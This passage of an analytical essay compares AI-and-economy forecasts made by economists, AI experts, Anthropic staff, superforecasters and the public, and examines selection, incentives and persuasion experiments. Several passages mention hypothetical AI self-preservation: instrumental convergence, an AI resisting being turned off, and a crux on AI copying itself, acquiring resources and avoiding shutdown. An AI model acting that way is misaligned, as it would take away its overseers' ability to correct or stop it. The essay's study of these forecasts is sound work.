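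Published forecasts also can't show what Acemoglu would predict if he assumed the AI progress that Korinek does, or the reverse. Conditional forecasts allow this kind of comparison, and those in Karger and colleagues' survey suggest that economists and AI experts disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy. Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2050 in the three scenarios by its average probabilities gives growth of 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. If economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities but kept their own growth forecasts, their figure would stay at 2.6%. If they kept their own probabilities but adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts, it would rise to 3.6%. Mixing medians and averages is crude, and no respondent gave these exact numbers, but nearly the whole gap comes from the growth forecasts.

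Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average chance forecast only slightly faster growth than other economists, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. If economists disagreed about growth because they disagreed about AI, this difference should have been large.

Still, the survey is less decisive than the decomposition makes it look, because its scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Someone forecasting growth in 2050 has to guess how AI will change over the following 20 years. Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI experts forecast growth of 2.6% in 2050, compared with 2.0% for economists, and they might expect AI to catch up in the 2030s. The decomposition would count that disagreement about AI as one about the economy.

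The 2030 forecasts have the opposite problem because they cover growth in 2025–2029, much of which would come before the AI in the rapid scenario existed. Even a firm believer in explosive growth might expect little of it in those years.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. An economist who expects slow progress will forecast lower growth for the merged scenario than one who expects moderate progress, even if they agree on all the economics. Judging by the economists' median forecasts and the spread in their probabilities, this hidden disagreement might account for about 2% of the total variance. That is several times the 0.3% the decomposition attributes to disagreement about AI, but much less than 16.1%.

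Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem with the rapid scenario. It combines many abilities and has no upper limit, so one person who accepts it might imagine AI that just meets the description, while another might imagine a superintelligence. The researchers think this had a limited effect. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

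Each claim could be true of different people. Ordinary economists and AI staff seem to disagree mainly about the economy, while Acemoglu and Amodei may disagree mainly about AI. To test this, researchers would need conditional forecasts from the people who published the extreme numbers. They could ask about growth in the five years after AI reaches a given level of ability, whenever that happens, and add a scenario beyond "rapid". Besiroglu and Clancy made similar conditional forecasts in their 2023 debate, but they were only two people.

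### A second panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2025, surveys economists, computer scientists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month. In February 2026 its members answered a shortened version of the same questionnaire. Karger and colleagues compare answers from 54 economists, about as many superforecasters, 51 computer scientists, and 126 AI experts from industry and policy.

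| Median answer in the panel | Economists | Computer scientists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 15% | 23% | 15% |
| Growth in 2050, overall forecast | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2050, rapid progress | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

Economists' and AI experts' overall forecasts for 2050 no longer differ. Their forecasts under rapid progress still differ by 2.0 points, close to the 1.8 points in the main survey. The gap in the main survey was somewhat uncertain because the margins of error for the two medians overlapped slightly. Finding it again with more than twice as many AI experts makes chance a less likely explanation.

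The computer scientists gave rapid AI progress a lower chance than the economists did, but they expected it to have a larger effect on growth. This doesn't fit the idea that technical people expect more growth because they are more excited about AI. The computer scientists' forecasts for 2050 were much closer to those of the AI experts, though the two are separate groups in the panel. Technical training might explain this, if people who know how AI systems work can better imagine what those systems would do, or if computer scientists know less about the obstacles to adoption. So might a shared technical culture. The panel data don't include attachment to any group, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

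The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% among economists in the main survey, but both groups forecast 2.5% growth for 2030 overall. The matching forecasts add little to the evidence that beliefs about AI don't matter much. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, raising its probability by 10 percentage points should raise the forecast by a tenth of a point, which would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

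### Who took part, and what they saw

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the questionnaire. They then excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. People willing to spend eight hours answering questions about AI and the economy are unusual, even when they are paid $100 an hour.

The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, less often cited and more likely to be European than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which made little difference to the results, but they couldn't correct for differences in opinion between those who took part and those who didn't. Economists who think the subject is hype and engineers who think growth statistics will soon be meaningless both had little reason to take part. If both groups stayed away, the results would make the professions look more alike than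 they are.

The researchers invited every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, the members of a prominent panel of US economists and other leading names, but only two of them are in the final sample. They recruited the industry staff at random from research and engineering teams, so the sample provides little evidence about the executives and essayists who make the boldest forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that they only partly captured this group's view.

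The forecasting page also prominently displayed a chart of past growth. Its latest value was 2.4%, and the overall median forecasts for 2030 in all four groups were between 2.4% and 2.5%. The researchers suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the chart. If so, it would have pulled everyone towards the same number and hidden differences between the professions. But past growth is good evidence about future growth, so a careful forecaster might have ended up near 2.4% without the chart. Hiding the chart from a random half of the respondents would have shown how much it affected their forecasts.

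When the researchers calculated the variances, they treated growth forecasts above 10% as 10%, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. This doesn't affect the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave central forecasts of 10% or more for 2050 under rapid progress, so the limit removes much of the difference between their forecasts and other people's. The estimate that profession accounts for about 2% of the variance is therefore probably too low.

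The researchers also had to drop people who gave inconsistent answers. For growth in 2030, this removed 7% of the economists' answers and 22% of the AI experts', which left fewer than 40 AI experts in that part of the decomposition.

The survey did find differences between groups on policy, where 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Yet the two groups had nearly the same overall growth forecast for 2030. Economists' training and values clearly separate them from other people on some questions, but don't seem to do so when they forecast growth over the next few years.

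### What this means for social identity

The results suggest that joining a profession is not enough to give someone its stereotypical forecast. Most of the people working on AI who answered do not expect explosive growth. The economists also departed from the cautious official view. Their 2.5% forecast for 2030 was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, most of which were around 2%.

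If economists kept their forecasts low out of loyalty to their profession, people outside it should forecast more growth. Yet superforecasters gave the same overall median as the economists for both 2030 and 2050. Under rapid progress, their 2050 forecasts were half a point above the economists' in the main survey and 0.6 points below them in the panel. This agreement makes professional loyalty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because superforecasters relied on historical growth more than any other group did and may have deferred to economists on an economic question.

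Identity could also affect forecasts without creating a gap between professions. The middle half of economists' overall forecasts for 2050 covers only one percentage point, compared with 3.4 points for AI experts. Pressure to conform would produce a cluster like this, but so would a shared education or relying on the same chart of past growth. The survey can't distinguish between these causes.

Profession is also a poor measure of attachment to a group. Of the 69 economists, 24 were in the group that studies AI, and some of them may identify more with AI researchers than with other economists. The AI experts include think-tank researchers whose job may be to criticise AI companies. In their written explanations, the policy researchers mentioned the risk of an AI investment bubble more often than any other group. Combining people with such different loyalties would make any effect of identity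 look smaller in the averages.

The professions disagree most about the question with the least evidence, which is economic growth two decades from now in a world with extremely capable AI. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because a forecaster can defend almost any answer when there is so little evidence. Honest differences in expertise would also produce it, because people fall back on what they know best when there is no data.

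The medians also don't show that the two groups differ mainly in their highest forecasts. For 2050 under rapid progress, the lowest quarter of economists forecast 3.0% or less and the lowest quarter of AI experts 3.1% or less. The highest quarter of economists forecast 4.5% or more, while the highest quarter of AI experts forecast 10% or more. Some of the AI experts with very high forecasts might have gone to work on AI because they already expected it to transform the economy.

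## Do people who work in AI forecast differently because of where they work?

The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey came from many companies and think tanks, so their forecasts can't show the effect of any single workplace. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff expected far more from AI than the public did. It is harder to tell whether working at Anthropic gave them those expectations.

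### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix, describes the two samples. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments.

Both groups predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether companies would use it. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Other questions covered how widely people would adopt AI, how independently it would work, how much time it would save, and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs.

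The table below combines results from Sacher and colleagues with figures from an Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The last three rows compare staff with US workers instead of all adults, and the final row includes only workers who use AI in their jobs.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
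| Expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could do 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

Staff and the public had similar views of present-day AI. About a quarter of each group thought it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But for each task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

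The public, unlike staff, could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that option on each question. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%.

Anthropic staff expected more disruption as well as more progress. Most thought US unemployment would exceed 12% in 2030, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 内部调查*, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. The current rate is 4.2%.

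Anthropic sells AI and, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, has filed to sell shares to the public, so it has an interest in how investors interpret a survey of its own employees. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, who co-wrote the survey, gives a different reason for publishing it. He thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there may show what will happen elsewhere. Many economists doubt this because they expect other companies to adopt AI much more slowly.

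### Do staff disagree about AI or about the economy?

Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into the economic model behind Anthropic's three scenarios. The median US adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030. The median Anthropic employee's answers implied 17.1%, which is faster than the company's own "extreme" scenario, which reaches 15.4%.

The model calculated these rates, and the respondents might not agree with them, so we shouldn't assume that most Anthropic employees would forecast 17%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast was growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. The periods differ slightly, but the model probably produces much higher growth than people would forecast themselves.

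The calculation also applies the same economic assumptions to everybody. An economist who expected severe bottlenecks and an engineer who expected none would get identical growth rates if they gave identical answers about AI. So the gap between 5.4% and 17.1% comes from the survey answers and can't reflect disagreement about bottlenecks. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap.

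The answers about unemployment are better evidence on economics. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups.

This could produce very different forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone expects 5% unemployment if AI can do none of their work, and adds one percentage point for every tenth of their work that it can do. A US worker who gives the average answer of 28% would forecast 7.8% unemployment, and an employee who gives the staff average of 75% would forecast 12.5%. Their forecasts would differ because they disagree about what AI can do, even though they agree about how it affects jobs.

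Sacher and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's staff and the public probably don't hold different theories of the labour market. This supports Cunningham's view that the dispute is about AI itself, whereas Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects. Both results can be right, because Anthropic didn't compare its staff with economists. Unemployment is also a different question from growth. An economist could agree that automation eliminates jobs and still expect the tasks left to people to limit output.

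The similar relationship might even mean that the staff are reasoning poorly. Anthropic's jobs are unusually easy to automate, since many involve writing code or documents, so its employees should be cautious about using their own work as a guide to everyone else's. If they extrapolate from it as readily as other people do, they may be making the mistake that Moll and Imas suspect insiders make. But the relationship may not come from extrapolation, since people might give high answers to both questions just because they expect rapid progress.

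### Better information and better tools

Anthropic employees can often try models before the public can. If this private knowledge explains their forecasts, employees who work with unreleased models should expect more progress than colleagues who don't, and outsiders' forecasts should move closer to the staff's once the models are released.

TecnoAndroid objects that privileged access should also have affected what staff said about today's AI, yet they agreed with the public on that. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because staff may have learned more about how quickly models are improving than about what any one model can do. Some of the public may also have overestimated current AI, which would make the two groups agree by accident.

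Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. This is the direction the private-knowledge explanation predicts, but news coverage or people's own experience with AI could also have caused the rise.

Employees of AI companies also use AI far more than most people do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An engineer who watched that happen has evidence that a programmer at an ordinary company lacks.

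If daily use explains the gap, outsiders who use AI heavily should give similar forecasts to Anthropic's staff. Their forecasts are closer to the staff's than those of people who have never used it. The share who thought AI would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030 was 28% among US adults who had never used AI tools, 56% among those who regularly used them at work, and 96% among Anthropic's staff.

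When asked about their own jobs, US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular users among them expected 40%. The gap between Anthropic's staff and all US workers is 47 percentage points, and it falls to 35 when staff are compared with these regular users. Better tools could explain some of the remaining gap, because staff have larger AI budgets and work at a company organised around Claude. On the other hand, the staff sample includes lawyers and salespeople, who might give lower answers than engineers.

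Another survey, which Anthropic (2026) launched in April, linked Claude users' expectations to records of how they used AI. About 9,700 people responded. According to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*, those who delegated more work to Claude expected AI to take over a larger share of their tasks in the coming year. They may have learned what AI can do by delegating work to it, but people who already expected a lot from AI were probably more willing to delegate.

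Users with at least 15 years' experience in their job thought AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work than users in their first year did. Veterans may notice difficulties that beginners miss, or they may do harder work. They may also dislike the idea that software can replace skills they spent years learning. A trial could separate the effect of the tools from the kind of people who choose them. It would give a random half of a company's workers the same models and budgets that Anthropic's staff have, then compare the two halves' forecasts a few months later.

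### People who already believed

Selection, in which people join a group because of what they already believe, can produce a large gap in forecasts between workplaces without changing anyone's mind. If five students honestly expect human-level AI in 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 years, and only the two who expect it within 30 years go to work on it, a survey of those two will give an average forecast of 15 years. The average of all five is 46 years, even though none of them reasoned badly.

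In 2015 AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found that people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) predicted human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts considered selection a likely cause, because people who think human-level AI is a century away have little reason to make a career of building it. But the comparison couldn't rule out that the AGI researchers knew more or had adopted their colleagues' views.

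A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues found that forecasts can vary with background even within one occupation. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. Workplace and access to technology seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between people who published at the same conferences. The survey didn't establish whether the gap came from different information, different cultures or something else.

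If selection explains the gap at Anthropic, new employees should already hold the company's typical views when they join. If conformity explains it, they should start closer to outsiders and move towards their colleagues over time. At least one earlier company questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked employees when they had joined.

Comparing new and long-serving employees could still mislead. The people who joined in 2021 took a job at a small company when fewer people expected rapid progress, so they may have been more convinced of it from the start. Employees who became sceptical may also have left. A better study would survey applicants before they receive an offer and survey all of them again a year later, including those who didn't get the job.

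New employees learn about AI while getting to know their colleagues, so if their forecasts move towards the company's view, they could be treating colleagues' views as evidence (informational influence), trying to fit in (normative influence) or responding to the technology itself. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would help to identify the normative part. The *Claude at Work Survey* would be unsuitable for this because it collects each employee's name in the first question.

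Anthropic's staff are more pessimistic about unemployment than US workers are, although other surveys have found optimism among people who work on AI. CoinGeek's *Pew Research data reveals truth about AI usage* (2025) reports that 64% of the US public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, but only 39% of AI experts did. The questions and dates differ, but a general tendency among insiders to play down job losses would not explain both results. Staff may have picked up a gloomier view at Anthropic, or the company may attract people who already worry about AI's effects.

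Not everyone at the company emphasises imminent job losses. Fortune (2026) quotes a forecast McCrory published under his own name in July, in which he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. He could still agree with colleagues who expect 12% by 2030, since the forecasts cover different periods.

### Wishes and money

An older test examined a more personal motive, the hope of living until advanced AI can cure ageing. The writer Kevin Kelly used the name "Maes–Garreau law" for forecasters' supposed tendency to predict that such AI will arrive before they die. If the law were true, a 30-year-old might predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10.

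In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they die. They compared 95 dated predictions with the year in which each predictor could expect to die, and found no such tendency. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made.

This counts against one form of wishful thinking but not others. A forecaster might want to see human-level AI during their career, or might choose a date near enough to interest an audience and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. The predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish them, so they can't show what researchers in general believed.

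Money gives AI company employees a more obvious reason for wishful thinking. A comparison of employees with large and small shareholdings would have to account for when they joined, because early employees usually have the most valuable shares and may also have been the strongest believers. Researchers could compare people hired for similar jobs just before and just after a sharp rise in the company's valuation. Both groups would have joined with much the same information, but the earlier group would have made far more money.

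Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may also let researchers compare employees' forecasts from before and after they can sell their shares. If owning shares keeps employees' forecasts optimistic, those who sell should become less optimistic. But employees may sell because they have already become less optimistic, so researchers would learn more from those who sell for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

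A third test would compare employees' forecasts for their own company with their forecasts for its competitors, to separate hopes for an employer from beliefs about the technology. Shares in Anthropic should gain more value if Anthropic makes a discovery than if a competitor makes it first, so employees motivated by their holdings should be especially optimistic about their own company's models. Expecting equally rapid progress from every leading company would be weaker evidence of this motive, although success elsewhere could still raise the value of the whole industry.

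In their main findings, Sacher and colleagues compare staff as a whole with the public, and don't separate employees by shareholding or length of service. Some of the answers are consistent with an interest in the company's success. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% of staff expected Anthropic's workforce to grow within a year, even though they thought AI would be able to do most of their work by 2030. Staff would find it convenient to believe that other people will lose their jobs to automation first, but a fast-growing company may need more staff next year, whatever happens by 2030.

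A gap like this can also arise without financial incentives. Many of the researchers whom AI Impacts classified as working on artificial general intelligence made their predictions when the field was small and offered little prospect of wealth, but they still gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

### Does knowing the vocabulary change the forecast?

People who work on AI disagree about its dangers, and some of that disagreement may come from what they have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or postgraduate training in machine learning. Field asked about catastrophe, not growth, but it is again hard to tell whether the answers reflect knowledge or group membership.

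Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival.

People who knew AI safety terms better tended to be more worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in that belief).

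Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI-caused catastrophe, cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the arguments. Both explanations assume that familiarity with the arguments makes people more concerned. But people might instead learn the safety vocabulary because they are already worried, or pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same friends.

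Field's recruitment makes it hard to tell whether people in AI forecast differently because of where they work. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, and all nine of their published average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that as few as seven of them answered those questions.

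Even a small group of safety researchers could produce much of the correlation Field found between familiarity and agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Suppose seven of the 86 respondents were safety researchers, they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Given how much less the safety researchers agreed with the statement, they would create a correlation of about −0.17, similar to Field's, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Reporting the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this had happened.

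People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many had apparently accepted a central part of the argument without learning its name.

The safety researchers also agreed more strongly than industry engineers and researchers that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, with an average score of 3.57 compared with 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. If commercial interest were the main influence, industry should have given the higher score. But both groups were tiny, and "industry" included people outside the leading AI companies, who may have had little to gain.

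Field also tried to change people's minds by randomly assigning them one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss catastrophe. None had a clear effect. If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, the warnings should have increased concern. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People also rarely revise their view of a whole field after five minutes of reading.

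A better survey would ask people to explain the arguments in their own words, including the best arguments against worrying. If knowledge matters, people who can explain why an AI might resist being turned off should be more concerned, even if they have never heard the term "instrumental convergence". If group membership matters more, knowing the term should predict concern even among people who can't explain the idea.

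## What happened when the two sides tried to persuade each other?

The people in Field's experiment spent only a few minutes on their readings. The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants much longer. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued for four months about AI and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposing views for eight weeks to work out why they disagreed, this time concentrating on AI. Both projects included a question about very fast economic growth.

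### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other published accounts give the reverse. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. The rest included graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

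Participants first forecast alone and later argued in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so they also rewarded people for predicting what the other group would say. A superforecaster could earn that reward by correctly predicting that the AI experts would say 25%, without being persuaded that 25% was right.

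The median AI expert's probability of growth above 15% in a single year before 2100 stayed at 25%, while the median superforecaster's fell from 5% to 2.5%. The experts' odds of such growth went from about six times the superforecasters' odds to thirteen times. The superforecasters may have found the experts' case weaker than they had expected, or they may have followed other superforecasters who gave lower numbers, and the medians fit both explanations.

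The groups also finished far apart on the dangers of AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy did not settle which group deserved more trust.

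Some readers thought the two groups had never properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments about extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Another complaint was that hardly any of the experts knew machine learning well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) also quotes a participant, Peter McCluskey, who had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent advances were hype. When he met some, he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. His account shows one way a group can shape a debate without changing what anyone wishes were true, since people who mostly talk to those who agree with them don't practise defending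 the basics.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The follow-up ran in April and May 2023 as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom they expected to put that chance above 10%. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

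| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of this looks like persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they had changed their forecasts because politicians and the public were taking AI's risks more seriously. Only one cited anything like an argument from the debate, saying they better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and their mean fell even though their median rose. No comparison group made forecasts without debating, so we can't tell how much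 the news alone would have changed people's forecasts.

If each side had considered the other as reliable as itself, both would have ended at about 12.5% by averaging their probabilities, or near 2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more weight to the sceptics' tiny numbers. Neither group moved close to either figure, so each must have given the other's opinion very little weight.

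### An uneven contest

The experiment gives better evidence that long exposure to the case for concern fails to convert committed sceptics than that long exposure to the sceptical case fails to convert concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Only the sceptics had assigned background reading, which included Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who worked on these risks at DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. The concerned participants had no equivalent programme of sceptical material.

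Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics. The organisers found other concerned participants through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI, and they often share friends, employers and reading lists, so 11 similar forecasts from them may reflect much less independent judgement than 11 forecasts from unconnected people. The same applies to nine superforecasters who learned to forecast in the same kind of tournament.

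Choosing people with strong opposing views also left out anyone in the middle. Someone who wavered between 1% and 10% might have been much easier to persuade. People who haven't yet formed a view might be easier still, so the result provides little evidence about how newcomers would respond to the same arguments.

The format may even have encouraged group loyalty. It divided people into two named camps, and some participants wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". One sceptic accused the concerned team of spending too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and the moderators had to step in a few times when discussions turned combative. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group even though they had been divided on a much more trivial basis. But several sceptics objected to their label because they regarded even a 1% risk as alarming, so they hadn't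 simply adopted the identity the organisers gave them.

The largest limitation for the dispute about growth is that the experiment used superforecasters in place of economists. There is some justification for this, since the two groups gave the same median growth forecasts in the 2026 survey of both professions. But economists' careers are affected by the opinions of referees and colleagues, while a superforecaster's standing depends mainly on a record of accuracy. If professional status keeps economists' growth forecasts low, an experiment on superforecasters would not detect this effect.

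People in other fields show similar stubbornness. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Such scholars can often run a study together and argue about the new results, whereas the AI forecasters had eight weeks to discuss events decades away.

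### Did they misunderstand one another?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The most hopeful was that the groups hadn't engaged enough to understand each other, in which case more conversation would fix the problem.

Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other camp and had to summarise that person's views. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups largely agreed that the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also agreed on the main arguments for concern, including that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people want, and that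 companies have incentives to be careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the matching lists "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding. They made the comparison themselves and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group, but some people still complained that their opponents had missed the point. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without seriously considering that it might be right. So the matching lists make ignorance an unlikely explanation, but they don't help to choose between different starting beliefs and motivated reasoning.

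### How to score a crux

If the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years, they could agree in advance on events that would settle the argument. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes of this kind, and all but one of the final set were due to resolve by 2030. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth.

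To score a crux, each person gives the probability that the event will happen and the probability of catastrophe if it does. The rest follows by arithmetic. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower this to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to today's 25%:

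0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the forecasts a person might later hold has to match their current forecast, because someone who already expects to become less worried should lower their forecast now. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since that alone would account for the entire 0.1%.

A good crux reduces a person's uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this with logarithms, and one way to write the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is:

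uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 1 for a forecast of 50% and 0 for complete certainty. In the example, it is 0.811 at 25%, 0.335 at 6.2% and 0.878 at 29.7%. The expected uncertainty after the event's outcome is known is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769. Learning that outcome removes 0.042 of the original 0.811, about 5%. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

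This invented example is about as informative as the median concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question was just under 10% as informative as a crystal ball. Most questions were far less informative than that, and many were uninformative to the typical person in either camp.

A separate score measures whether an event would bring two people's forecasts closer together. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being turned off. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, while a concerned participant, whom it calls Yael, put it at 22.9%.

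If METR found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and they would disagree less. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities. That makes the expected gap about 21.7 percentage points, compared with 22.7 now. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, resolving the crux would be expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement.

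The two sides would therefore converge mainly if years passed without AI showing dangerous abilities, which would reassure people like Yael. If METR did find such abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

Some economic questions didn't work as cruxes. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. But learning the answer wouldn't have changed the typical person's forecast of catastrophe in either group. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and danger, and some pointed out that the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

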